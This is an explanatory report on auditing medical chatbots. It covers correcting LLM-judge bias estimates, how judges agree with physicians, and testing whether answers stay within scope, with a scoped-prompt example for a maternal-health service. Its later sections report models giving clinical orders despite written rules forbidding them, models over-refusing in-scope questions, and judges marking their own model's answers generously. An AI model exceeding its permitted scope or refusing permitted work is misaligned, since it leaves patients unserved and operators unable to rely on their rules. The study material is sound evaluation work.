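One of the judges may still be good when kappa is zero, since OLMo's 24 flags could all be right. Authors should therefore publish kappa along with the four counts used to calculate it, because the counts immediately show that one judge flagged nothing.

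### From the flag rate to the true rate

A fairly accurate judge can still give a misleading rate of bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity (recall) and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate).

A judge's flags consist of the biased answers that it catches and the acceptable answers that it wrongly flags:

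observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of the charity's answers as biased. The true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.65, or about 4.6%. In 1,000 answers, about 46 are biased, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 954 unbiased answers, for a total of 80.

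If the specificity is 0.92 instead, the numerator is 0.08 + 0.92 − 1 = 0, so the true rate is zero and every flag is a false alarm. A difference of three percentage points in specificity therefore determines whether the formula shows any bias. With a specificity of 0.90, the formula gives −3.3%, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that this happens whenever the observed rate is below the false positive rate. The estimates are then inconsistent, perhaps because the judge makes fewer false alarms on these answers than on the ones used to test it.

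The charity would have to estimate the specificity from human-labelled answers. If the judge correctly passes 190 of 200 acceptable answers, the estimate is 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.92 to 0.98. The true rate of bias could then be between zero and about 9%, even if the other two figures were exact. With 1,000 acceptable answers, the range for the true rate narrows to roughly 3% to 7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

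A judge with low sensitivity underestimates how common biased answers are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, not judges of medical answers, and found a sensitivity of about 0.2. If a judge with that sensitivity made no false alarms and flagged 2% of answers, the true rate would be 10%. In one of the paper's tests, the judge flagged nothing, which is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

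The paper on bias and uncertainty also describes a method that avoids estimating the two error rates. Reviewers label a random sample of the answers. The tester takes the percentage they found biased, adds the judge's flag rate on all answers, and subtracts its flag rate on the sample. If the reviewers find bias in 5% of the sample, and the judge flags 9% of the sample and 8% of all answers, the simplest version estimates that 5 + (8 − 9) = 4% of all answers are biased. The full method weights the adjustment to reduce random error.

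Both methods assume that the labelled sample is representative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, estimated a judge's error rates on comparisons that involved AI-written reviews and also applied them to pairs of human reviews. The paper describes the assumption that the rates carry over as plausible but untested. A charity that measures a judge's error rates on one chatbot and reuses them for the next also risks using rates that don't apply.

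### Errors that differ between groups

Most bias audits compare two groups of patients, so the effect of judge error depends on whether the judge's error rates are the same for both. If they are, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as a gap of 6.5 points in the same direction.

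If a judge's error rates differ between patient groups, it can report a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose a service tells 40% of patients in each of two groups to see a clinician, but words the advice directly for one group and indirectly for the other. If the judge has no false positives but detects only 90% of the direct recommendations and 70% of the indirect ones, it will report rates of 36% and 28%, an 8-point gap caused entirely by its errors.

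This may be what happened with OLMo and Qwen. If each judge has the same error rates for both groups, the two should find a difference in the same direction, unless one is worse than guessing or chance reverses one of the results. At least one of the two judges therefore probably had different error rates on answers to detailed and undetailed messages. To correct a comparison between groups, a tester needs the judge's error rates for each group.

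### How closely judges match physicians

The evidence is more favourable when larger models judge medical quality. HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its automatic grader, and OpenAI had physicians make some of the same judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians.

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common label. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709, and the physicians reached between 0.57 and 0.73 with one another, depending on the theme. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 94% of the cases had only two physicians, most of these disagreements were ties, with no majority for a judge to match.

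Later graders show a similar level of agreement:

| Study | Grader against physicians | Physicians against each other |
|---|---|---|
| *MeditronFO* (2026) | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| *JHealthBench-L* (2026) | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |

*MeditronFO* tested Google's Gemma 4 on the full set of physician labels. *JHealthBench-L*, which adapts HealthBench for Japan, checked its graders on only 52 of the English cases, so its lower result may be partly due to chance.

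Two graders that match physicians about equally well can still give different scores. *MeditronFO* compared its Gemma grader's scores for one OpenAI model with the scores OpenAI had published. The Gemma grader's score was 6.4 points lower on the criteria that physicians had agreed on, but higher on the full benchmark. No single adjustment can therefore convert one grader's scores into the other's, so the paper compares models only under the same grader.

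OpenAI has since released a successor, HealthBench Professional. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that physicians tried to provoke failures in about a third of its examples, and that GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored human physicians. A grader's small preference for one style of answer matters more in a comparison like this, because the model and the physicians are likely to write differently.

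*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of LLM judges with physicians. Five models answered 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from German medical flashcards. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges then marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten physicians rated a core set of 200 questions. On this set, the best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority, while the average physician had a kappa of 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. The weakest judge, a small Gemma model, had a kappa of 0.327.

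The study also compared each judge's marks with the average mark that judges from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five models that judged their own answers marked them 8 to 16 percentage points above that average. Judges were also more generous to a related model in five of six comparisons. An operator who uses the same model to answer patients and to judge the answers is therefore likely to get inflated marks.

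The model judges rarely abstained. Seven of the nine abstained on about 0.5% or less of all answers, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of the easiest answers and 13.7% of the hardest. Testers therefore can't rely on a model judge to pass difficult cases to a person.

These results support using language models as judges, but they come from a simpler task than finding bias. The German judges had a reference answer to compare with, and HealthBench's criteria state what each answer should contain. A judge looking for a stereotype in an answer about contraception has no reference answer and has to notice an assumption that the rubric may not mention.

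### Judging stigma, omissions and tone

The closest evidence on bias comes from *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026), which used a judge to tag stigmatising statements in models' reasoning about people with mental illness. Some of the stigma is subtle, as when one model would accept a woman with depression into the family because her condition is treatable, which implies that a chronic condition would be a good reason to reject her.

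Two clinicians then rated the severity of 100 tagged statements. The researchers discarded 51, some because the clinicians saw little or no stigma in them and others because the stigma appeared only when the prompt cast the model as a therapist. On the remaining 49, the clinicians' ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.748, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily. This suggests that experts can agree on this kind of bias if it is clearly defined. The ratings can't be used to estimate how much stigma the judge missed, because the clinicians saw only statements that it had tagged. The judge also read models' reasoning rather than answers to patients. The researchers work for BetterHelp, an online therapy company.

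Judges are poor at spotting missing information. This matters because two of the six kinds of bias in the EquityMedQA rubric are omissions, either of some groups or of social causes of illness. DeLucia and colleagues asked three judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, whether answers to patients left out anything important. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, excluding one setup that would have inflated the scores. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

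When a judge model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission only 24.6% of the time. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn her about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge's explanation cited a missing list of symptoms that should make her stop. A developer who revised the answer using only the judge's explanation would have left out the clinician's warning. GPT-5 Mini also assessed whether the explanations matched, so the 24.6% figure is a language model's estimate.

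Tone is also difficult for language models to judge. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) found that GPT-4o rated its own medical answers as more empathetic than four human annotators did. The gap was largest where the annotators disagreed. Sympathetic phrases could lead such a judge to miss condescension in an answer.

A judge may also have its own social biases. *BiasScope* (2026) lists several, including a preference for answers that fit racial stereotypes or Western values. A judge that prefers Western values might mark down an answer that suggests involving a mother-in-law in a decision about contraception, even if the patient had asked how to involve her. The list defines these biases but doesn't measure how common they are. Swapping the identity words in a finished answer, as is done with toxicity classifiers, can expose some of them.

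### How often medical studies check their judges

Few studies do this. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges:

| Check on the judge | Studies (of 49) |
|---|---|
| No human experts involved | 13 |
| No test for any bias in the judge | 36 |
| Tested whether the order of answers mattered | 3 |
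| Tested whether the judge favoured its own model | 2 |
| Tested fairness across patient groups | 1 |

The 36 studies that did involve experts used a median of three. The larger review of 134 studies found that model judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts in the studies that reported a comparison. Judges in the other studies may well be worse. Only 4 of the review's 24 studies on medical knowledge and question answering dealt with bias, robustness or fairness.

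The MedJUDGE review also found that 27 of the 49 studies used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges. If a model has learned a myth about skin thickness, a judge trained on similar text may have learned it too and approve an answer that repeats it. Several judges from the same family would then agree on the wrong verdict.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues estimate how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of voting. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time when their errors are independent, and about 11% when the errors are strongly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.6. They assumed this coefficient based on general research rather than measuring it on medical answers. Still, the estimate fits the German study, where the best panel of five judges had a kappa of 0.695 and the best single judge 0.694.

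### Using judges in a bias audit

Several judges are therefore more useful for exposing disagreement than for voting. Liu and colleagues recommend using more than one and publishing how well they agree, and their own contradictory result supports this. The charity could use three judges from different developers, none related to the model that writes its answers. It should report each judge's results separately, with the counts used to calculate each kappa. If two judges disagree about which group gets worse answers, the charity doesn't yet have a finding, even if the p-values are very small.

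The charity also needs answers labelled by people. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives one way to set a standard for the judge. Three senior physicians marked answers to 159 items, and their majority vote served as the reference. The judge was acceptable if its macro F1 reached at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included their average. The second condition is too generous because a smaller test gives a wider interval, which helps a poor judge pass.

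A judge that detects insults to people with schizophrenia may miss an answer that ignores a patient's poverty, so one overall score isn't enough. The charity needs a labelled sample for each kind of bias it wants to report, with raters who are familiar with the patients concerned. Estimating a recall of about 70% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 80 biased answers per sample. If a kind of bias occurs in 1 answer in 100, reviewers would have to read about 8,000 ordinary answers to find that many, so the charity will probably have to write some examples or provoke them with adversarial questions. These examples tend to be more blatant than the bias in everyday answers, so the judge's recall will probably be higher on them than on everyday answers.

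## Measuring when an answer goes outside the system's scope

Out-of-scope answers should be easier to measure than bias, because the operator decides what is out of scope and can write it down. However, scope can mean a limit on topic, task or evidence, and each needs its own test.

### Topic, task and evidence

| Limit | Example of a violation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A cancer information service writes a lasagne recipe | Is the subject on the operator's list? |
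| Task | A service that may only inform tells a user that she is pregnant, or what dose to take | Does the answer do something that the operator leaves to clinicians? |
| Evidence | A service that must rely on approved leaflets suggests a herbal tea that none of them mentions | Can a reviewer find a passage that supports each claim? |

A reviewer can usually tell from the question alone whether its topic is in scope, though some cases are unclear. For example, a patient whose mouth is sore after chemotherapy might reasonably ask a cancer service for a soft-food recipe.

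Judging what task an answer performs requires reading it. One useful check is whether a sentence could appear unchanged in a leaflet for all patients. "A late period has several possible causes" passes this check, but "Pregnancy is the most likely explanation for what you describe" fails it. The check works less well for doses. Many leaflets give the standard dose of folic acid, but the same words become a recommendation when a user has just asked what she should take. The operator therefore has to decide in advance whether the service may state standard doses.

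*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of the evidence limit, built from 2,000 news articles. A language model listed the facts in each article. The researchers then hid a third of the facts at a time, had the model guess what was missing, and turned the guesses that the article didn't support into questions. These questions sound as if the article should answer them. Search programs looking for the best match among all 2,000 articles picked the source article about half the time, even though it didn't contain the answer. A health service can likewise retrieve a leaflet that looks relevant and still have no approved basis for its answer.

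The models in the study, which are now old, often answered questions that could not be answered from the article. When told simply to answer from the article, GPT-3.5 recognised only 14% of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable, and Meta's Llama 3.3 recognised 71%. Llama reached 92% with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step and to state if the question could not be answered from the article. The second instruction may explain much of the improvement. This part of the study used only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

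### Building a scope test

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends testing whether a system refuses or redirects requests that go beyond its declared function. To do this, the charity that runs the maternal-health service would first write its scope as a list of acts:

| The service may | The service may not |
|---|---|
| Discuss periods, pregnancy and contraception | Help with unrelated requests, such as a tax return |
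| Answer from the approved leaflets | Add medical claims that the leaflets don't support |
| Explain how a pregnancy test works | Tell a user whether she is pregnant |
| List common causes of a symptom | Pick the likeliest cause in her case |
| Explain what a medicine is for | Tell her to start, stop or change it |
| Send her to a clinic, helpline or emergency department | Tell her that she doesn't need to see anyone |

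Telling a user "that sounds normal, no need to worry" breaks the last prohibition, because it is a judgement about her health and she may stay at home because of it. This prohibition is easy to forget because such an answer is kind and names no disease or drug.

Next, the charity collects questions. Some should be clearly in scope and others clearly out of scope in topic, task or evidence. It also needs borderline questions, such as "Can I take paracetamol for this headache?", where a leaflet gives general advice but the user wants a decision about herself. Two reviewers sort the questions before they see any answers, so that a persuasive answer doesn't change their view of what the service should have done. They then label each answer. These counts are invented:

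| Questions | Permitted answer | Broke a rule | Only refused or redirected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 270 | 6 | 24 | 300 |
| Out of scope | 40 | 30 | 130 | 200 |
| Borderline | 55 | 25 | 20 | 100 |

The charity should report two main figures:

- **Violation rate** = out-of-scope questions whose answers broke a rule / all out-of-scope questions = 30/200 = 15%
- **Wrongful refusal rate** = in-scope questions that the service refused or only redirected / all in-scope questions = 24/300 = 8%

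It is easy to improve either the violation rate or the wrongful refusal rate alone. For example, a service that refuses every question has a violation rate of zero and a wrongful refusal rate of 100%.

The charity should also break down the violation rate by type of limit. Suppose 50 of the 200 out-of-scope questions concern topic, 100 concern task and 50 concern evidence, and the service breaks a rule on 1 (2%), 23 (23%) and 6 (12%) of them, respectively. A topic classifier, which labels the subject of each question, would catch few of the 23 task violations, because a request to diagnose a late period, for example, is on an approved topic.

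The six violations on in-scope questions also matter. A user might ask only how soon a pregnancy test works, and the service might answer correctly but add that she is probably pregnant. If 95% of real questions are in scope, 10,000 questions would produce about 190 violations on in-scope questions (2% of 9,500) and 75 on out-of-scope ones (15% of 500). A test made up entirely of out-of-scope questions would miss the larger group. The service would also wrongly refuse about 760 in-scope questions.

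With only 200 out-of-scope questions, the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate runs from about 10% to 20%. Even if the charity had found no violations, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

The borderline questions need a separate row because the reviewers may disagree about the right response. For instance, they might disagree about whether "pregnancy is a common cause at your age" picks a cause or only lists one. If their agreement on these questions, measured by kappa, is low, the charity should rewrite the rule before concluding that the service is at fault.

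### Generating test questions automatically

Amazon researchers Lopez-Martinez and Bafna (2024) generated test questions on a much larger scale to find medical answers that a general model should not give without proper testing, or should give only with a referral to a professional. They presented the work, *Detecting sensitive medical responses in general purpose large language models*, at the Machine Learning for Health symposium.

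The question set began with 40 templates for questions a shopper might ask, such as which product to buy for a symptom or how to use a medicine. Software filled the templates with product names and uses from a US Food and Drug Administration drug-label database, and with conditions from an international list of diagnoses, producing about 4.7 million questions. Anthropic's Claude 2, a 2023 model, could then rewrite each question in the voices of five invented characters. In samples of 4,500 questions, the rewriting increased the number of different words from 1,786 to 8,740.

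Claude 2 also answered 4,500 of the rewritten questions, and one person sorted the answers into four types. The researchers trained several small language models to do the same sorting, using 4,000 of the answers, and tested them on the other 500. These are the results for the largest, a version of Google's Flan-T5:

| Type of answer | Share of the 4,000 answers | Detector's precision | Detector's recall |
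|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 1% | 100% | 80% |
| Refuses and refers to a professional | 23% | 87% | 79% |
| Answers and refers | 65% | 85% | 93% |
| Answers without a referral | 10% | 48% | 26% |

Claude 2 therefore answered about three-quarters of the questions. The detector did worst on answers with no referral, which Lopez-Martinez and Bafna considered potentially the most harmful. It found 12 of 47, though elsewhere the paper counts 50 such answers in the test set. The detector's average scores are much higher, partly because they give equal weight to plain refusals, of which the test had only five.

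The researchers also report that for 59% of the original questions, at least one of the five rewritten versions got a different type of answer. They take this as evidence that rewriting exposes more faults. But the detector classified the answers by type, and it mislabelled about 16% of the test answers. If each rewrite independently had a 16% chance of getting a different label, about 58% of the questions would have at least one rewrite with a different label. Some of the differences are probably real, but detector errors could account for many.

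The four types don't measure scope violations in a service that is allowed to inform. An explanation of how a pregnancy test works would count as "answers without a referral", although the charity set up its service to give such explanations. An answer that diagnoses the user and then tells her to see a doctor would count as "answers and refers", the apparently safer type. The charity could keep these labels, but it would also need to label whether each answer broke a rule.

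### Disclaimers and referrals

A disclaimer warns the user that the system is not a medical professional or that its answer doesn't replace professional advice. A referral advises the user to see a professional. Two studies of these warnings seem to contradict each other.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions to 17 language models, three times each. They found far fewer disclaimers in the answers of newer models:

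| Models' release year | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and models from the same year differed widely. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%. But the rate also fell within model families, as with Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 2025, which added a disclaimer to only 2.1%.

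Disclaimers were rarest in answers to questions about medication safety and drug interactions, which might well lead users to change what they take. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its mental-health answers but only 0.3% of its answers about medicines.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) tested four models on 227 real messages from patients with undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional. This is compatible with the finding by Sharma and colleagues that by mid-2025 models had largely stopped warning that they were not doctors, because their study did not count "consult your doctor" as a disclaimer. Reis placed each answer on a five-step scale, from no disclaimer to an urgent referral, and recorded only the highest step it reached, so an answer with both a disclaimer and a referral counted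 as a referral.

A doctor and a psychologist had rated 40 of the 227 messages as highly urgent. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent messages, but they differed in how often they told the patient to get help urgently:

| Model | Clear or urgent referral | Number of urgent referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 87 |
| Grok 3 | 89% | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74% | 51 |

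GPT-4o gave only 23 urgent referrals, two of them for low-urgency messages, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency messages did not get one. Claude gave 87, so at least 47 were for messages the raters considered less urgent. Some of these mismatches may not matter, because the high-urgency group included patients who needed a timely appointment rather than immediate care.

The raters judged that online advice was enough at first for 77 of the messages, but three of the four models usually told even these patients to see a doctor. When nearly every answer includes a referral, it doesn't help patients decide whether they need to see a doctor.

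GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own. Its agreement with two doctors (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.415 to 0.707, depending on which model had written the answers, while the doctors' agreement with each other ranged from 0.583 to 0.756. Neither study measured how often an answer diagnosed or prescribed, so their figures can't be used as violation rates.

### Whether a disclaimer keeps an answer in scope

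Suppose the maternal-health service replies, "I'm not a doctor, but pregnancy is the most likely explanation for what you describe." Despite the disclaimer, it has picked a cause for the user's symptoms, which the charity's rules forbid. Ending the answer with a referral wouldn't change that, although referrals are useful and the rules allow them.

The best argument for disclaimers is that they may change what users do, but the evidence Reis cites is mixed. One study suggests that disclaimers alone have little effect on how people see AI-written content or act on it. In another, people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. A disclaimer may therefore reduce the harm from a violation, and an operator could reasonably require one, but its effect on behaviour doesn't determine whether the answer broke a rule.

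The violation rate can depend heavily on how reviewers treat disclaimers. If 24 of the 30 violations in the invented test carried a disclaimer, and the reviewers accepted those answers as in scope, the rate would fall from 15% to 3% even though the advice was the same. Reviewers should record the forbidden act, the disclaimer and the referral separately.

Some cautious wording keeps an answer in scope. For example, "I can't tell whether you're pregnant, but a home test can" states the service's limit instead of a diagnosis and gives the user a way to find out.

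### Instructions that models did not follow

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether written rules could stop models from making specific clinical recommendations. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3 to act as a support tool in a doctor's office. The instructions allowed the models to support a professional's judgement but not to replace or direct it, and specifically warned against giving a diagnosis or treatment order in an emergency. The researchers then asked about preventive care and five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke and opioid overdose, repeating each scenario five times per model.

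None of the final answers about preventive care broke the rules. In the emergencies, all 25 of GPT-4's answers did, as did 13 of Llama 3's 25. Adding 48 examples from FDA guidance to the instructions left these overall rates unchanged. A plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do lowered GPT-4's rate to 80% with the short instructions and 68% with the examples. Llama 3's rate fell to 36% with the short instructions but rose to 76% with the examples.

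In four of the preventive-care conversations, Llama 3 displayed a specific recommendation and then quickly replaced it with an apology. Counting only final answers misses these recommendations. A user could have read them, so the charity should test everything that appears on the screen, not only the final answer.

Answers that broke the rules were sometimes the right ones. For example, GPT-4 advised calling the emergency services and giving naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, and bystanders are encouraged to do both. Weissman and colleagues' judgement that all the recommendations were clinically appropriate is doubtful, because their own examples include advice from Llama 3 to give aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose. Aspirin is not a standard treatment for either.

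The study is small and the models are old, so its percentages don't describe current systems. But it shows why a scope needs a rule for emergencies. If a pregnant user reports heavy bleeding, the charity's service should tell her to call the emergency number immediately. Reviewers should count a vague or delayed referral as a failure, because otherwise a service would score well for withholding urgent advice.

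### Where information ends and a medical device begins

The operator, not the law, sets the system's scope, but the operator needs to know when changing it could turn an information service into a regulated product. US law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, which can be to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so software can be a device.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains which software for health professionals is exempt. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

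1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A prioritised list of treatment options can meet the third criterion, but an order for a specific treatment does not. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends it and meets the other criteria. Software for time-critical decisions still fails the fourth criterion because a professional has too little time to check its reasoning, so the emergency answers that Weissman and colleagues collected would probably count as device-like.

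This exemption doesn't cover services for patients. According to the same guidance, software that gives patients or caregivers recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition meets the definition of a device, while software that only provides general education does not. The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes medical dictionaries, lists of emergency hotlines and tools for finding the nearest clinic, provided that the software makes no clinical assessment of the patient.

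Between these two groups are functions that may be devices but that the FDA considers low-risk and does not currently intend to regulate. The FDA lists several that resemble the charity's work, including educational information for pregnant people. The list also covers software that turns a checklist of symptoms into possible conditions and advice on when to see a professional. For the charity's service, the divisions would probably look like this:

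| What the operator intends the service to do | Probable status in the US |
|---|---|
| Explain pregnancy tests and give clinic addresses | Not a device |
| List possible causes from a checklist of symptoms and advise when to see a professional | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not currently intend to enforce the rules |
| Diagnose a user's late period or recommend a dose for her | A device |

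The middle row is the least certain for a chatbot, because the FDA's example describes a fixed checklist, and a language model that answers in free text can easily move from listing causes to choosing one. The guidance is not legally binding, and operators outside the United States have to follow their own countries' rules.

Disclaimers also matter more in law than in a scope test, because regulation depends on a product's intended use. Weissman and colleagues attribute the lack of FDA regulation of general models to developers' statements that the models are not for medical advice. Critics argue that a product's actual purpose should count for more than such statements. Martin and Peile, in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, includes diagnosis from symptoms, and call the product an unregulated medical device.

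One accidental diagnosis probably wouldn't change the legal status of a service its operator designed only to inform. But an operator that keeps finding diagnoses in its test results and does nothing to prevent them would have a harder time arguing that it never intended them.

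## Keeping a system in scope with prompts and topic classifiers

If a service breaks its scope rules, its operator can rewrite the system prompt or add a classifier that screens questions before the model answers them. Rewriting the prompt is cheaper and takes effect immediately, but the model may not follow it. A classifier may misclassify a question, but software can enforce its decision every time.

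### The parts of a scoped prompt

For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote scoped prompts for 21 imaginary assistants. One of them, CareCompanion, helps patients prepare for appointments, keep track of their medicines and follow up afterwards. Its prompt has eight parts: an introduction, the main role, allowed behaviour, forbidden behaviour, instructions for dealing with users who try to change the rules, a fixed sentence for declining out-of-scope requests, sample answers and a summary.

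A shorter prompt for the charity's maternal-health service might contain these lines:

| Part | Line in the prompt | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You give general information about periods, pregnancy and contraception. You are not a doctor or midwife. | Scope violation (topic) |
| Allowed tasks | Use only the leaflets supplied with the question. You may list common causes of a symptom, explain how tests work and say what a medicine is for. | Scope violation (evidence) |
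| Forbidden tasks | Do not say which cause is likeliest for this user. Do not tell her to start, stop or change a medicine, or that she doesn't need to see anyone. | Scope violation (task) |
| Emergencies | If she reports heavy bleeding, severe pain, a fit or thoughts of suicide, begin with the emergency number. | Late or vague referral |
| Redirection | If you can't answer part of a question, say so in one sentence, answer the rest and name the clinic. | Over-blocking |
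| Tone | Do not blame her or comment on her choices. | Toxicity |
| Background | Do not assume anything about her family, faith or relationship that she has not said. | Bias |
| Language | Reply in the language of her last message, in short, plain sentences. | Bias |

The charity's prompt differs most from CareCompanion's in its redirection line. CareCompanion's prompt instructs the system to decline every out-of-scope request with the same apology. If a user asks "Am I pregnant?", the charity's service can tell her that a home test will answer the question, instead of only apologizing.

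The tone line resembles the guidelines that reduced toxic output in the study by Asgari and colleagues. The background line is less certain to work, because the Indian reproductive-health chatbot still ignored the role of women's families after extensive work on its prompts.

Some health products use much tighter prompts. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, describes HopeBot, which screens people for depression. Its prompt fixes the scoring and the order of the questions, and discourages the model from leaving the script. A prompt this strict suits a questionnaire but not a service that has to answer whatever users ask.

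### What each part adds

Lei and colleagues also tested how much the parts contribute. They started with the introduction alone and added one part at a time, then asked each assistant in-scope questions and unrelated exam questions on subjects such as mathematics. These are the results for three open models:

| Model | Measure | Introduction only | First 4 parts | First 6 parts | All 8 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
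| Llama 3.3 | Unrelated questions refused | 18% | 33% | 85% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 | In-scope questions accepted | 100% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | Unrelated questions refused | 30% | 44% | 75% | 82% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | In-scope questions accepted | 77% | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| Mistral Small | Unrelated questions refused | 89% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | In-scope questions accepted | 91% | 88% | 78% | 72% |

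The fourth part of the prompt, a list of forbidden tasks, helped Llama less than one might expect. Adding the fifth part, which covers users who try to change the rules, raised Llama's refusal rate the most, from 33% to 73%. That part also includes a reminder to stay strictly within scope, which may explain much of the increase. Adding the sample answers and the summary then lowered the rate by 14 percentage points.

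The paper's conclusion that longer prompts have little influence on in-scope questions is roughly true of Llama but not of Mistral, which wrongly refused 9% of these questions with the shortest prompt and 28% with the longest.

Larger commercial models from 2025 did better with the full prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each refused at least 95% of the unrelated questions and accepted about 95% or more of the in-scope ones. Smaller models from the same companies were inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 8% of the unrelated questions, while GPT-4o mini refused 98% of them but accepted only 65% of the in-scope ones. An operator who switches to a cheaper model therefore has to repeat the scope test, even with the same prompt.

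All these figures concern limits on topic. A model that declines a mathematics question may still tell a user that she is pregnant.

### Why models don't always follow the prompt

A language model reads the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of text, with markers that show where each part came from. Developers train models to give some parts priority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) uses the term "instruction hierarchy" for the question of which instruction prevails when two conflict. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by the developer's messages and then the user's.

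This priority is a learned tendency, and a user's message can override it. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, cites studies in which models resolved conflicts between instructions with only moderate accuracy, and one in which they sometimes followed the lower-priority instruction more reliably. The clearest medical example is a study by Weissman and colleagues, in which GPT-4 broke its written rules in every emergency answer.

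Long conversations may also make a prompt less effective, but the evidence is mixed. When Lei and colleagues put in-scope questions before an out-of-scope one, the decision changed in about 3% to 6% of cases for Gemma and Mistral and never for Qwen. An earlier mistake had a larger effect on some models. Once Llama 3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, had answered one out-of-scope question, its refusal rate for unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Phi-4's rate fell from 88% to 59%, but Mistral's and Gemma's barely changed.

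Waaler, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health*, tested a GPT-4 chatbot that explained schizophrenia from a manual for patients and carers. They talked to it until it began to drift towards advice on activism, social skills or diet, and then had another language model ask four more leading questions. Three people scored each reply from 0 to 4, and only 3 of the 36 replies had a median score of at least 3. The researchers then added other models that checked each reply, rewrote bad ones and sent warnings back to the chatbot. With these checks, 29 of 36 replies reached that score.

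The improvement is large, but the score doesn't measure scope alone. A reply could earn full marks for advice that wasn't in the manual if it admitted this and told the user to check, even though the advice would still be out of scope. One researcher wrote the prompts, programmed the system and designed the tests, so the checking layer may do less well on conversations he didn't anticipate.

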